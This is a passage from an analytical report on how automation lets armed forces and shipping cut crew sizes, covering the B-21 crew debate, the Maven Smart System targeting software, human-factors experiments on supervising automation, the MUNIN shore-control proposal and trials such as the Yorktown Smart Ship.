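Removing a post from an aircraft saves one person per crew, while removing a round-the-clock post from a ship saves three. A squadron with 20 crews would need 100 people to fly the C-130H and 60 to fly the C-130J.

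The P-8A carries two fewer people than the P-3C it replaces. Equipment replaced both flight engineers and the in-flight technician, who kept the aircraft running, and the Navy added a sensor operator to help search for submarines. Defense Media Network lists two operators for sonar and two for other sensors on the P-8A, compared with three sensor operators in all on the P-3C. The P-8A is a modified Boeing 737, an airliner that already flew without a flight engineer, so the Navy eliminated those two posts by choosing a newer airframe.

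The Air Force plans to remove another post from the B-52, reducing the crew to four. In 2024 it gave L3Harris a $34 million contract to modernise the cockpit so that one person could do the work of both the navigator and the electronic warfare officer, according to ClearanceJobs' *The B-52 Future Cockpit Modernization and Crew Reduction* (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-52 Stratofortress* instead lists the radar navigator's position as the one to be cut. Ware, in *B-52, party of four*, an undated Air Force article, reports that the B-52 school was about to graduate its first class trained to fly as four. If those crews start work before their aircraft have new cockpits, the first crew reductions will come from dividing the work differently.

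### The B-21 crew decision

The B-21's cockpit has room for two people. From August 2025 to July 2026 the Air Force debated whether the second should be a pilot or a weapon systems officer. Both plans had a crew of two, but they differed in how many people aboard could fly the aircraft and how many pilots the Air Force would have to train.

The earlier plan for the B-21 was two pilots, as on the B-2. In a memo to the Air Force's leaders on 15 August 2025, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers, recommended one pilot and one weapons officer instead. Trimble's *Weapon Specialist Could Replace One Pilot In B-21 Cockpit*, in Aviation Week, first reported the memo. Bussiere argued that, besides flying and releasing weapons, the crew would have to manage sensors, work against enemy radar and communications, direct other forces during a battle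 and change the plan in flight. In the passages quoted in TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*, he gives this mix of skills as his reason and does not mention automation.

Accounts differ on how firm the plan was. Bussiere wrote that the B-21 "will be crewed" this way, and Exchange Monitor (2025) described the memo as approving the switch. That November, the Air Force told TWZ that it had not decided and that the memo was only a recommendation.

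A weapons officer in the second seat would almost certainly have had to fly some of the time, because a lone pilot could not stay alert through the longest bomber missions. The longest B-2 flight lasted over 44 hours, and the 2025 strikes on Iran took about 37, according to The Aviationist's *B-21 Raider Plan Could See Second Pilot Replaced with WSO* (2025). B-2 pilots take turns sleeping on a cot behind their seats. Aviation Week compared the proposal with the F-15E fighter, whose weapons officers learn to fly the aircraft in an emergency, and said a B-21 weapons officer would probably also learn to land the bomber.

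General Stephen Davis, who succeeded Bussiere after he retired, discussed the question in January 2026. He said the Air Force had held the same debate over the B-2 and had chosen two pilots partly because of the aircraft's cost and how many the service was building. He also recalled that the first B-2 pilots needed experience as navigators or weapons officers, a requirement the Air Force later dropped. *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes both remarks.

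On 9 July 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that the B-21 would have two pilots. According to *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, leaders had analysed the aircraft's capabilities and found that two pilots best suited its missions. The announcement does not describe the analysis. The Air Force also said it would train selected weapons officers and combat systems officers (who handle navigation, sensors or jamming on other aircraft) as pilots and assign them to the B-21 to keep their combat experience. It will therefore look for Bussiere's mix of skills in people who can also fly, much as it did with the first B-2 crews. It announced a similar retraining plan in 2020, but The Aviationist found it unclear whether anyone had completed the training.

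Commentators have suggested several other reasons:

- **Safety and rest.** Trevithick notes that a second pilot adds a margin of safety and lets one sleep while the other flies. The Air Force mentioned "extended-duration" missions in its announcement but did not say that fatigue decided the matter. It had already faced criticism over plans to fly tankers with one pilot in some emergencies.
- **Automation.** Air Data News' *B-21 automation drives USAF plan to retrain bomber crew officers as pilots* takes the decision as a sign that software will do much of the work of the missing weapons officers. The Air Force did not say this.
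- **Keeping people.** Air & Space Forces Magazine, in a passage quoted by ClearanceJobs, suggested that retraining could build up the pilot force quickly and retain officers who might leave as older jets retire. This is close to the Air Force's own wish to keep their experience, but the Air Force did not mention pilot numbers.

The pilot shortage, which Exchange Monitor put at 2,000 in November 2025, would if anything have been a reason to choose Bussiere's plan. With one crew per aircraft, a fleet of 100 B-21s would need 100 pilots under his plan and 200 with two pilots in each crew. Both numbers would be higher if each aircraft had several crews.

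TWZ also guessed from Bussiere's proposal that the secret B-21 might already carry software able to act as a co-pilot. There is better evidence that the Air Force wanted the bomber to be optionally crewed, meaning able to fly with or without people aboard. A 2015 Pentagon audit lists this among its requirements. According to Stassis, the Air Force still plans versions with and without pilots. TWZ considered uncrewed flights a distant aspiration, partly because of the risk of sending such an expensive and secret aircraft out alone.

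### How the Maven Smart System works

In a command post, software can replace people who collect and relay information. A widely cited example is the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, when American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe how a detection becomes a strike:

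1. The system brings satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals together on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.
2. Computer-vision models, which have learned to recognise objects from examples, search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks what the model has found and confirms or corrects the label.
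4. Staff establish where the target is, whether they may lawfully attack it and how important it is.
5. An algorithm suggests and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, using their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user compares them and picks one.
6. The system passes the request up the chain of command, where someone approves or refuses it.
7. The chosen unit attacks, and analysts use new images to judge the damage and record it in the system.

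This process keeps a human in the loop, because people check the label, choose the weapon and approve the strike. But if they approve strikes very quickly, they may have little time to think about each one.

Maven saves labour mainly by reducing the work between these decisions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said people had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

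Newer versions also use large language models, which can answer written questions about the data and suggest courses of action. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models make it a further five times faster. CSIS does not explain how the official measured either gain.

### The claim that 20 people matched 2,000

Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the best-known estimate of how many people Maven can replace. She reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and a cell of about 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Taken literally, this is a cut of about 99 percent, far deeper than any navy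 or air force has made in a ship's or aircraft's crew.

Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped build the system and had reason to think well of it, though they were also the people who knew how it worked. CSIS and a 2026 CSET report repeat the comparison, but both take it from Probasco, so they add no independent support.

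Where Probasco makes the comparison, she does not say whether the two groups matched on targets handled per day, time from detection to strike, or the share of targets correctly identified. The measure matters because a small cell could work as fast as a large one and still make more mistakes.

The two groups may also have done different work. The corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simulations and end with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. It could repeat the exercises and improve the software between them, in 90-day cycles. The 2003 cell worked during an invasion, against an enemy who could move, hide and shoot back.

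The headcounts are also hard to compare. A cell can benefit from 2,000 people without all of them working in it, and some may have been intelligence staff who also did other work, though CSET's 2026 report describes them as "a team of 2,000". A wartime cell also has to work around the clock, so if the 20 people were a single shift, three shifts would need 60.

The figure of 20 also seems to leave out people who supported the cell from elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped develop the system. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Some of the work had moved from the command post to software companies, much as moving maintenance to people on land helped shrink the Zumwalt's crew.

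If all 2,000 people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data, as Cukor estimated for analysts, and software had eliminated all of that work, 60 people could have done the rest. That is three times the size of the corps's cell. Cukor was relying on memory and describing only analysts, so this calculation cannot disprove the claim, but it suggests that faster data gathering alone would not explain a hundredfold reduction. The exercises are reasonable evidence that Maven saves a lot of clerical work, but the ratio of 100 to 1 is too poorly defined to use in planning the size of a headquarters.

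### Maven in the Iran war and the size of headquarters

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS, which calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. CSIS does not separate Maven's effect from that of other factors, such as how many aircraft and missiles the force had and how many targets its planners chose before the war. It also does not say how many people worked on the strikes, so the war is better evidence that Maven works at a large scale than that it works with a small staff.

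Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the war, said on 11 March that AI tools could reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. In an update the same day, cited by CSET, he put the total at 5,500 targets. Based on media reports, CSET considers Maven central to keeping up this pace.

The first day's strikes averaged about 42 targets an hour. Army leaders hope units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, which is one every 3.6 seconds.

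A smaller targeting cell does not necessarily make a headquarters smaller, because commanders can give the spare staff other work or have them look for more targets. Probasco's figure covers one cell in exercises. To measure the change in a whole headquarters, an army would have to compare the number of positions before and after it adopted the software, and check whether the work had moved elsewhere. The number of Maven users does not measure this change, since it mostly reflects how widely the military has adopted the software. That number passed 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it has since reached about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months.

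CSET expects similar software to reduce the staff needed to supply ammunition to artillery units and to plan each day's military flights, a process that now takes 72 hours. Both uses are proposals. CSET found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which exists only in individual units, on PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit designed.

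## Laboratory research on people supervising automated systems

When armed forces automate a task, the people who used to do it often watch a machine do it instead. Researchers have studied this supervision in simulators for more than fifty years. In a laboratory, they can change the automation while keeping the task, the training and the number of people the same, whereas a navy that cuts a crew almost always changes several of these at once. The experiments therefore isolate the effects of automation well, but they are a poor guide to crew size, because most test one person at a time, and to fatigue, because many sessions last only half an hour.

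A supervisor's attention can fade, and skills can decay without practice. When the machine hands back control, the supervisor may not know what is going on. People can also trust a machine too much or too little.

### Attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to catch the faults that the system occasionally missed. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system caught far fewer of the missed faults than those with the variable one. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants did it well whether the system's reliability was constant or varied.

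The participants could monitor the machine, but they stopped checking it when it behaved consistently and they had other work to do. Small crews often work under both conditions, because a sailor who watches the pumps, generators and fire alarms together always has something else to do, and navies try to buy machinery that behaves consistently.

### Skills

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

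The experiment includes no record of how well the same pilots performed these tasks before they flew automated aircraft, so it is only indirect evidence that their skills decayed. If the pattern holds at sea, an officer who takes the helm once a week may still steer well but get slower at working out where the ship is. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) argues, plausibly but without data, that remote operators who seldom intervene will also lose "ship sense", a feel for how the vessel is moving.

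### Taking back control

A person who has only been watching needs time to notice a problem, work out its cause and choose a response. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, lists three reasons, from earlier work by Endsley and Kiris, why supervisors lose track of what is happening. They grow complacent, they take in information passively because they are not using it to steer, and the automation changes or removes the feedback they would get from doing the job themselves. For example, an officer watching an autopilot sees a number on a screen instead of feeling the rudder respond, as they would when steering by hand.

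Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested handovers with gamers and professional navigators. Participants watched one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes and then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. Some had a decision-support system. Participants did worse with three vessels, with less time to intervene and without decision support. Neither group did better overall.

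Longer monitoring made people more bored but had only a minor effect on how well they intervened. This is some evidence against the idea that boredom is the main danger. But half an hour of monitoring is short compared with a watch of four or six hours, and people in an experiment have good reason to expect something to happen soon.

### Trust

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, asked university students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of the land around Fort Sill, a US Army base, with a decision aid that gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

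False alarms can also destroy trust. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes this problem for a submarine's fire control technician, who helps track other vessels and plan weapon use. In the paper's concept, the technician also watches a display of security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. A hostile connection may appear on the same list as an outdated printer. The crew cannot fix some faults at sea, and some alerts never clear.

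Conklin and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 85 to 99.4 percent of alarms were invalid. If 95 percent of a submarine's alerts were false, a technician who ignored all of them would be right 19 times out of 20, but ignoring a real intrusion could be disastrous.

### How many craft one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out. It has two inputs. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. (Olsen and Goodrich call this interaction effort, because much of it is thinking, which is hard to time.)

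They first work out the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to:

craft per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly on its own for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of the operator's attention. Each drone takes up 2 of every 12 minutes, or a sixth of the operator's time, so one operator can run 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 drones.

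This assumes that the drones need help one after another, at perfectly spaced intervals, and that the operator notices immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time. A drone waits when the operator is busy with another one, or when the operator hasn't realised that it needs help. Their version is:

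craft per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding 2 minutes of waiting to each interaction gives 10 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5, so the operator can run three drones. Cummings and Mitchell intend this as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many drones an operator will manage.

Workload is another reason to doubt the answer of six. Six drones that each need 2 minutes in every 12 would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four drones would take up 67 percent of the operator's time and five would take up 83 percent, so by this rule the limit is four even if no drone ever waits.

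Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times as 12 participants each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine were serving officers or in an officer-training programme, and nine had flown aircraft. None had operated a drone in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13.

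Lost awareness caused most of the waiting. Waiting from this cause averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones queued behind another drone. Typically, a participant forgot to order an attack and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier session into the formula, the result fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the decision support the participants had.

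Any waiting time increases the divisor and so lowers the calculated limit, which means the useful finding is the size of the drop. Cummings and Mitchell calculated these limits from times they recorded with four drones, and did not test anyone with two or eight. Queues get longer as drones are added, so a waiting time recorded with four probably understates the wait with eight.

Neglect time is also an imperfect measure of a robot's ability. Olsen and Goodrich point out that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its measured neglect time. An engineer could lengthen it just by making the robot slower. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, attributes the over-optimistic predictions of older fan-out models partly to mixing robot ability with human behaviour, and proposes measuring the two separately.

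### The proposal of six ships per operator

The best-known staffing proposal for uncrewed ships comes from MUNIN, a European research project on merchant ships that ran from 2012 to 2015. One person on land would supervise six ships on the open ocean. Porathe, who led the early design of the control centre, explains that the number came from a routine of spending ten minutes of every hour "virtually onboard" each ship.

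Six ten-minute checks fill the hour, so if one ship has an emergency that takes half an hour, the operator misses three checks on the others. The fan-out formula also gives a limit of six ships, since each ship goes 50 minutes without attention and then takes 10 (50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6), and so it also leaves no time for emergencies. Two minutes of waiting per ship reduces the limit to five, and keeping the operator below 70 percent busy reduces it to four. Another version of the routine shortens each check to five minutes and leaves half of every hour for watching all six ships at once, though each ship then gets less scrutiny.

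MUNIN planned to support its operators with a supervisor, a captain, an engineer and one relief operator for every 30 ships. The relief operator would have a workstation for six ships, and could take over an operator's other five ships while that operator dealt with an emergency on one. If a second emergency arose among the same 30 ships during the first, no relief operator would be free.

With the five regular operators, the centre has nine people for 30 ships, or about three ships per person. If all nine posts were staffed around the clock and each took five people to fill, as the US Navy assumes for posts on land, the centre would employ about 45 people. That is still a very small crew per ship, but larger than the figure of six ships per operator would imply.

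*D8.8 Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes the project's test of whether one operator could cope with six ships. The operator's screens showed 145 items of information in nine groups, with a green, yellow or red flag for each group. In the first two rounds, participants dealt with one event on one ship at a time, such as an engine fault or another vessel that failed to give way. The results did not contradict the claim that one person could cope, even when the operator had to take over with another ship four nautical miles away. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each would take eight minutes to cover that distance, far longer than the 20 or 60 seconds in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues.

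In May 2015 the project added a harder test, with alerts on one or two ships and radio calls as a distraction. Participants generally did well by putting the most urgent tasks first, though the work demanded more of their attention. MacKinnon and colleagues call the result for two simultaneous events "inconclusive" because they had analysed only limited data. A separate test of precise steering from land failed. They attribute this mainly to the steering software's limited functions and to participants having too little time to get used to the ship.

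MUNIN therefore showed that experienced mariners could watch six quiet ships and handle trouble on one, but it did not establish what happens when several need help. Porathe thinks one person can safely monitor more than one ship on an uneventful ocean passage, and that keeping that person alert will be the harder problem. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares are more doubtful. Their *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* reports that it is difficult to monitor even one uncrewed vessel with current displays. Companies have moved cautiously, and a trial with three ships per operator began only in February 2026, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

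### Automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right. When it failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When it recommended something wrong, most students followed it, although their instruments showed the error and they had been trained to trust the instruments.

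The students with the computer had the same information as the others, plus a recommendation. They did worse because they used the computer instead of looking for themselves, so in this experiment the person was not an independent check on the machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national-security task. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice, which some were told came from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. An introductory course might therefore increase automation bias in recruits who start out sceptical. But the participants were members of the public, and soldiers who identify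 aircraft for a living may behave differently.

In the military drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, advice from the software distracted participants. One version of the decision support highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. Participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A recommendation could also solve one conflict and create another. Only three people used each version of the software, so the comparison between versions is weak.

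Newer AI systems can also explain their advice, which could help people spot mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and found that explanations improve people's understanding more consistently than their trust. Conklin and colleagues raise two problems with AI that investigates security alerts. It produces explanations faster than anyone can read them, and research on language models has found that the written reasoning often differs from the computation that produced the answer. A convincing explanation of this kind may make a technician more confident in a wrong answer, much like the students who trusted a poor decision aid after hearing why it might err.

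The same concern applies to Maven, targeting software that suggests labels for analysts to confirm or correct. If analysts fall into the habit of accepting the labels, they catch fewer errors than the procedure implies. None of these experiments measured how often Maven's users do this.

### Displays, training and adaptive automation

Researchers who favour automation reply that most of these failures come from poor design and preparation, and some evidence supports this. In the drone experiment, operators lost the least capacity with the version that armed and fired weapons by itself unless they objected within 30 seconds. The capacity calculated with the formula fell by 36 percent with this version and by as much as 67 percent with the others. However, a military might reject this version for reasons unrelated to workload, because it can fire without an operator's approval.

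Displays can help with handovers. Porathe has sketched a display that shows what has gone wrong, which rule applies, what the automation will do and how many seconds remain before it acts. In his example, another vessel has failed to give way and the ship will turn in 36 seconds. The ship acts even if nobody answers. This is an early design without test results. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulator test in which an operator who had a camera view as well as radar slowed down early and made a safer turn, but the result appears to rest on one operator's choices.

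The evidence on training is mixed. In the study by Horowitz and Kahn, more knowledge of AI was associated with less automation bias only at the highest levels of knowledge. In the handover experiment, professional navigators did no better overall than gamers, though the navigators had trained for a ship's bridge, where they can look out of the window. The failed steering test in MUNIN suggests that remote operators need practice on the particular ship and equipment they will use.

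Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the situation or the person's state. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested a simple form of it in the same kind of simulated flight as the complacency experiment. People caught few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then had to watch the engine gauges themselves for 10 minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than people whose automation had stayed on throughout.

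A ship could do something similar by having sailors run an automated system by hand for part of each watch, which would also give them practice. But this uses some of the labour that the automation was supposed to save, and the crew must still include people who know how to do the job.

A more ambitious system would estimate how busy a person is and adjust the work to match. According to Conklin and colleagues, laboratory systems can estimate workload with better than 90 percent accuracy, but they rely on body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which the researchers consider impractical on a submarine. They propose using data the boat already records. For instance, more than 15 nearby contacts or three manoeuvres in an hour would indicate a heavy load, and the software would then hold back unimportant alerts.

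They acknowledge that letting the software handle some alerts alone could create the problem it is meant to solve, because people who see fewer alerts may come to approve whatever the software does. As safeguards, the software would record every alert it handled alone and regularly make the technician review a sample. The scheme is still a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that a submarine's depth or manoeuvres predict how well its crew reviews alerts.

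### Applying the results to real crews

Experiments with students and simulators can show that a failure is possible and that one design causes it more often than another, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will happen at sea. The simulated drone missions ran several times faster than real ones to fit an attack into half an hour. In actual operations, decisions would be further apart, so operators would have shorter queues and more time to get bored.

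Failures are also far more common in a simulator. Participants may see several in an hour, while a sailor may stand watch for months before an alarm system misses a fire. The experiments therefore probably overestimate how well crews pay attention. They may underestimate crews in other ways, since a student with two hours of practice lacks the habits of a trained crew. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

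Small samples make the numbers even less certain. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) tested remote ship monitoring with four master mariners and one engineer. They had relevant experience, but five people are too few to show how often a rare mistake occurs. In the drone experiment, one unusually careless participant would have made up a third of a group and could have skewed its results.

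Most of the experiments also test one person at a console, without the rest of a crew. On a ship, a second person may notice what the supervisor has missed, or may assume that the supervisor is paying attention. These experiments cannot measure either effect, although the automation is often meant to remove that second person.

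## Trials with fewer people on ships and in cockpits

Trials can test how trained people manage as a crew when some of them are missing, which most laboratory experiments leave out. The US military has run trials on a cruiser, a retired landing ship, a tanker aircraft and a helicopter, and Europe's aviation regulator has overseen simulator trials with airline pilots. Most involved only a few runs, and some changed the equipment along with the number of people. They are therefore better evidence that a smaller crew can do a job than of how often that crew will fail.

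### The Smart Ship trial

In the mid-1990s the US Navy chose the cruiser USS Yorktown for Smart Ship, a project to test ways of running a warship with fewer sailors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Smart Ship*, a copy of a Navy report, the project also aimed to reduce the crew's workload, improve life aboard and make the ship readier for combat.

The Navy used a fibre-optic network with 27 small terminals to connect the ship's machinery to ordinary personal computers running Windows NT. A program called the Standard Monitoring Control System let sailors watch the engines and propulsion on a screen for signs of trouble. Sensors in the ship's compartments also sent data over fibre-optic cable.

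Reports differ on how much the crew was cut. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Sailors, More Sensors For Navy Ships*, the captain had eliminated 52 of the crew's 350 jobs, or 15 percent. Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) reports a 10 percent cut, saving more than $2.8 million a year. The project tried new working methods as well as new equipment, so neither figure measures the effect of the computers alone.

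The number of sailors assigned to damage control fell by 60, from 124 to 64. Only 52 jobs were eliminated, so at least 8 of those 60 sailors must have stayed aboard in other work. The captain insisted that technology would make up for the smaller damage-control team.

### The Yorktown's loss of propulsion

On 21 September 1997, the Yorktown lost control of its propulsion off Cape Charles, Virginia. Navy officials said in Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) that a systems administrator had put bad data into a database, the software had tried to divide by zero, and the resulting overflow had crashed computers on the network. In Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998), officials instead said that a petty officer had entered the zero while calibrating a fuel valve. They said the ship was dead in the water for nearly three hours, while the earlier article says "several hours".

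The cause was also disputed. Navy officials blamed human error and said Windows NT was not at fault. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who worked for the Atlantic Fleet, traced the problem to Windows NT, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Smart ship*. He also argued that computers should tolerate bad data, since even a cheap calculator can handle a division by zero without stopping. Captain Richard Rushton, who commanded the Yorktown at the time of the dispute, rejected DiGiorgio's account. The control system's designers said a newer version could have prevented the crash.

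Several of these claims can be true together. A sailor typed a zero, a program accepted it, and the failure spread to other computers. Walsh's *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'* describes a cascade through the ship's electronic controls. Human error is a poor explanation by itself, because a zero is easy to enter and can legitimately stand for a closed valve. The division by zero happened in the database program, which is some evidence against blaming Windows alone but does not explain why one program's failure could stop a cruiser. Fleet officials said they had trained administrators to bypass and correct bad values, so they were relying on people to make up for a weakness in the software.

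The Navy had missed the problem in its assessments. Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) reports that the Navy's operational testers examined the ship in March 1997, found no major deficiencies and recommended the system for other ships. Two other Navy bodies judged it ready for the fleet. Two days before the failure, the Atlantic Fleet's surface force reported to the Navy's leadership that the Yorktown met all its mission requirements. The assessments showed that the system worked in ordinary use, but the Navy also needed to know what would happen when somebody made a mistake.

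The Navy went ahead with installing the control system on the other 26 cruisers of the class. The failure is evidence about automation but only weak evidence about crew size, because nobody compared the recovery with that of a full crew using the same computers. More sailors might have restarted the engines sooner, or they might have done no better.

### Automated firefighting on the ex-USS Shadwell

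The Naval Research Laboratory tested damage-control automation with real fires aboard the ex-USS Shadwell, a retired landing ship that it keeps in Mobile Bay, Alabama. From the late 1990s to 2001 it ran a programme there called Damage Control Automation for Reduced Manning. The programme combined several kinds of equipment:

- Sensors and cameras located the fire, so the crew did not have to send people to look for it.
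- Nozzles released a fine water mist. The droplets evaporate quickly, which cools the fire, and the steam displaces some of its oxygen. Mist also uses much less water than hoses, so the crew has less to pump out.
- Valves in the pipes that supply firefighting water measured pressure and flow. Water escapes from a broken pipe with much less resistance than it meets at a nozzle, so a valve could recognise a break and close by itself. On an older ship, sailors have to find the break and shut the valves by hand.
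- A computer gathered the reports and showed the state of the ship to a small control team.

The laboratory concluded that this equipment would let a much smaller team control the damage. These tests are better evidence of whether automation can replace firefighters than the Yorktown's trial, because researchers could set similar fires and change the equipment between them. But the Shadwell was at anchor, nobody aboard had to fight an enemy at the same time, and the participants knew a fire was coming. The researchers also had to simulate a missile hit. A real one could destroy the sensors, cables and pumps the smaller team depends on, and that team would have fewer people to take over by hand.

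### Two tanker flights without a co-pilot

The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which refuels other aircraft in flight, normally carries a pilot, a co-pilot and a boom operator, who guides the refuelling pipe into the receiving aircraft. On 25 October 2022 the Air Force flew two sorties in which only a pilot and a boom operator did the crew's work, according to the 22nd Air Refueling Wing's *McConnell completes KC-46 flight with limited crew*.

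On the first sortie the crew flew only circuits around the airfield. After a debriefing they flew a complete mission, in which they prepared the aircraft, took off, met another aircraft, took on and passed fuel, and landed. The boom operator sat in the cockpit with the pilot except when working the boom. Crews had practised extensively in simulators, and the flights took place in military test airspace.

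A second instructor pilot was aboard throughout as a safety observer, and another KC-46 with a full crew of experts flew alongside to give advice by radio. The trial therefore had fewer people doing the work, but no fewer pilots able to save the aircraft in an emergency. In its account, the wing does not say whether the observer stepped in, and it reports no measurements of workload or errors.

Two successful flights show that one pilot can complete the whole sequence of tasks in good conditions, but they provide almost no evidence of how often such flights would fail. Even if half of them failed, two in a row would succeed a quarter of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, the Air Force would need about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure. It can learn more from simulators, where it can simulate the pilot falling ill or a fire breaking out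 during refuelling.

### The European study of single-pilot cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone for part of a long cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which calls this extended minimum-crew operations, commissioned a study of whether it could be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty.

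European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up. The study considered a period of 150 minutes, including time to wake up and a handover briefing. If something went wrong, the flying pilot would have to wake the other one early. The woken pilot might then have sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and poor thinking that can last up to 35 minutes.

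Researchers ran two simulator experiments. In one, described in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested five two-pilot crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30, the captain began flying alone while the first officer slept in the next seat with electrodes on his face to record his sleep.

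Two crews completed the full solo period. In the other three, the captain learned after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so he had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The first two crews faced the same closure and fire about 40 minutes after the solo period ended, when the first officer had been awake for an hour.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several captains thought they had briefly fallen asleep. For the two who flew the full period, average sleepiness rose from 5 to 8.5 on a nine-point scale over the first hour and a half. Their boredom rose from 4.5 to 6 out of 7, while their workload fell from 2.5 to 1 out of 5, the lowest possible rating. One captain suggested that in an emergency the tired pilot at the controls could be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken.

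No crew flew the same route with both pilots on duty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from the effects of a short night and a long flight. The captains also had to go without the coffee and snacks they normally used to stay alert, and some sat still to avoid waking their colleague.

The first officers who had the full period slept for an average of 99 minutes. Those woken early slept for 38 minutes, according to recordings from two of the three. The table shows how long the crews took to deal with the fire.

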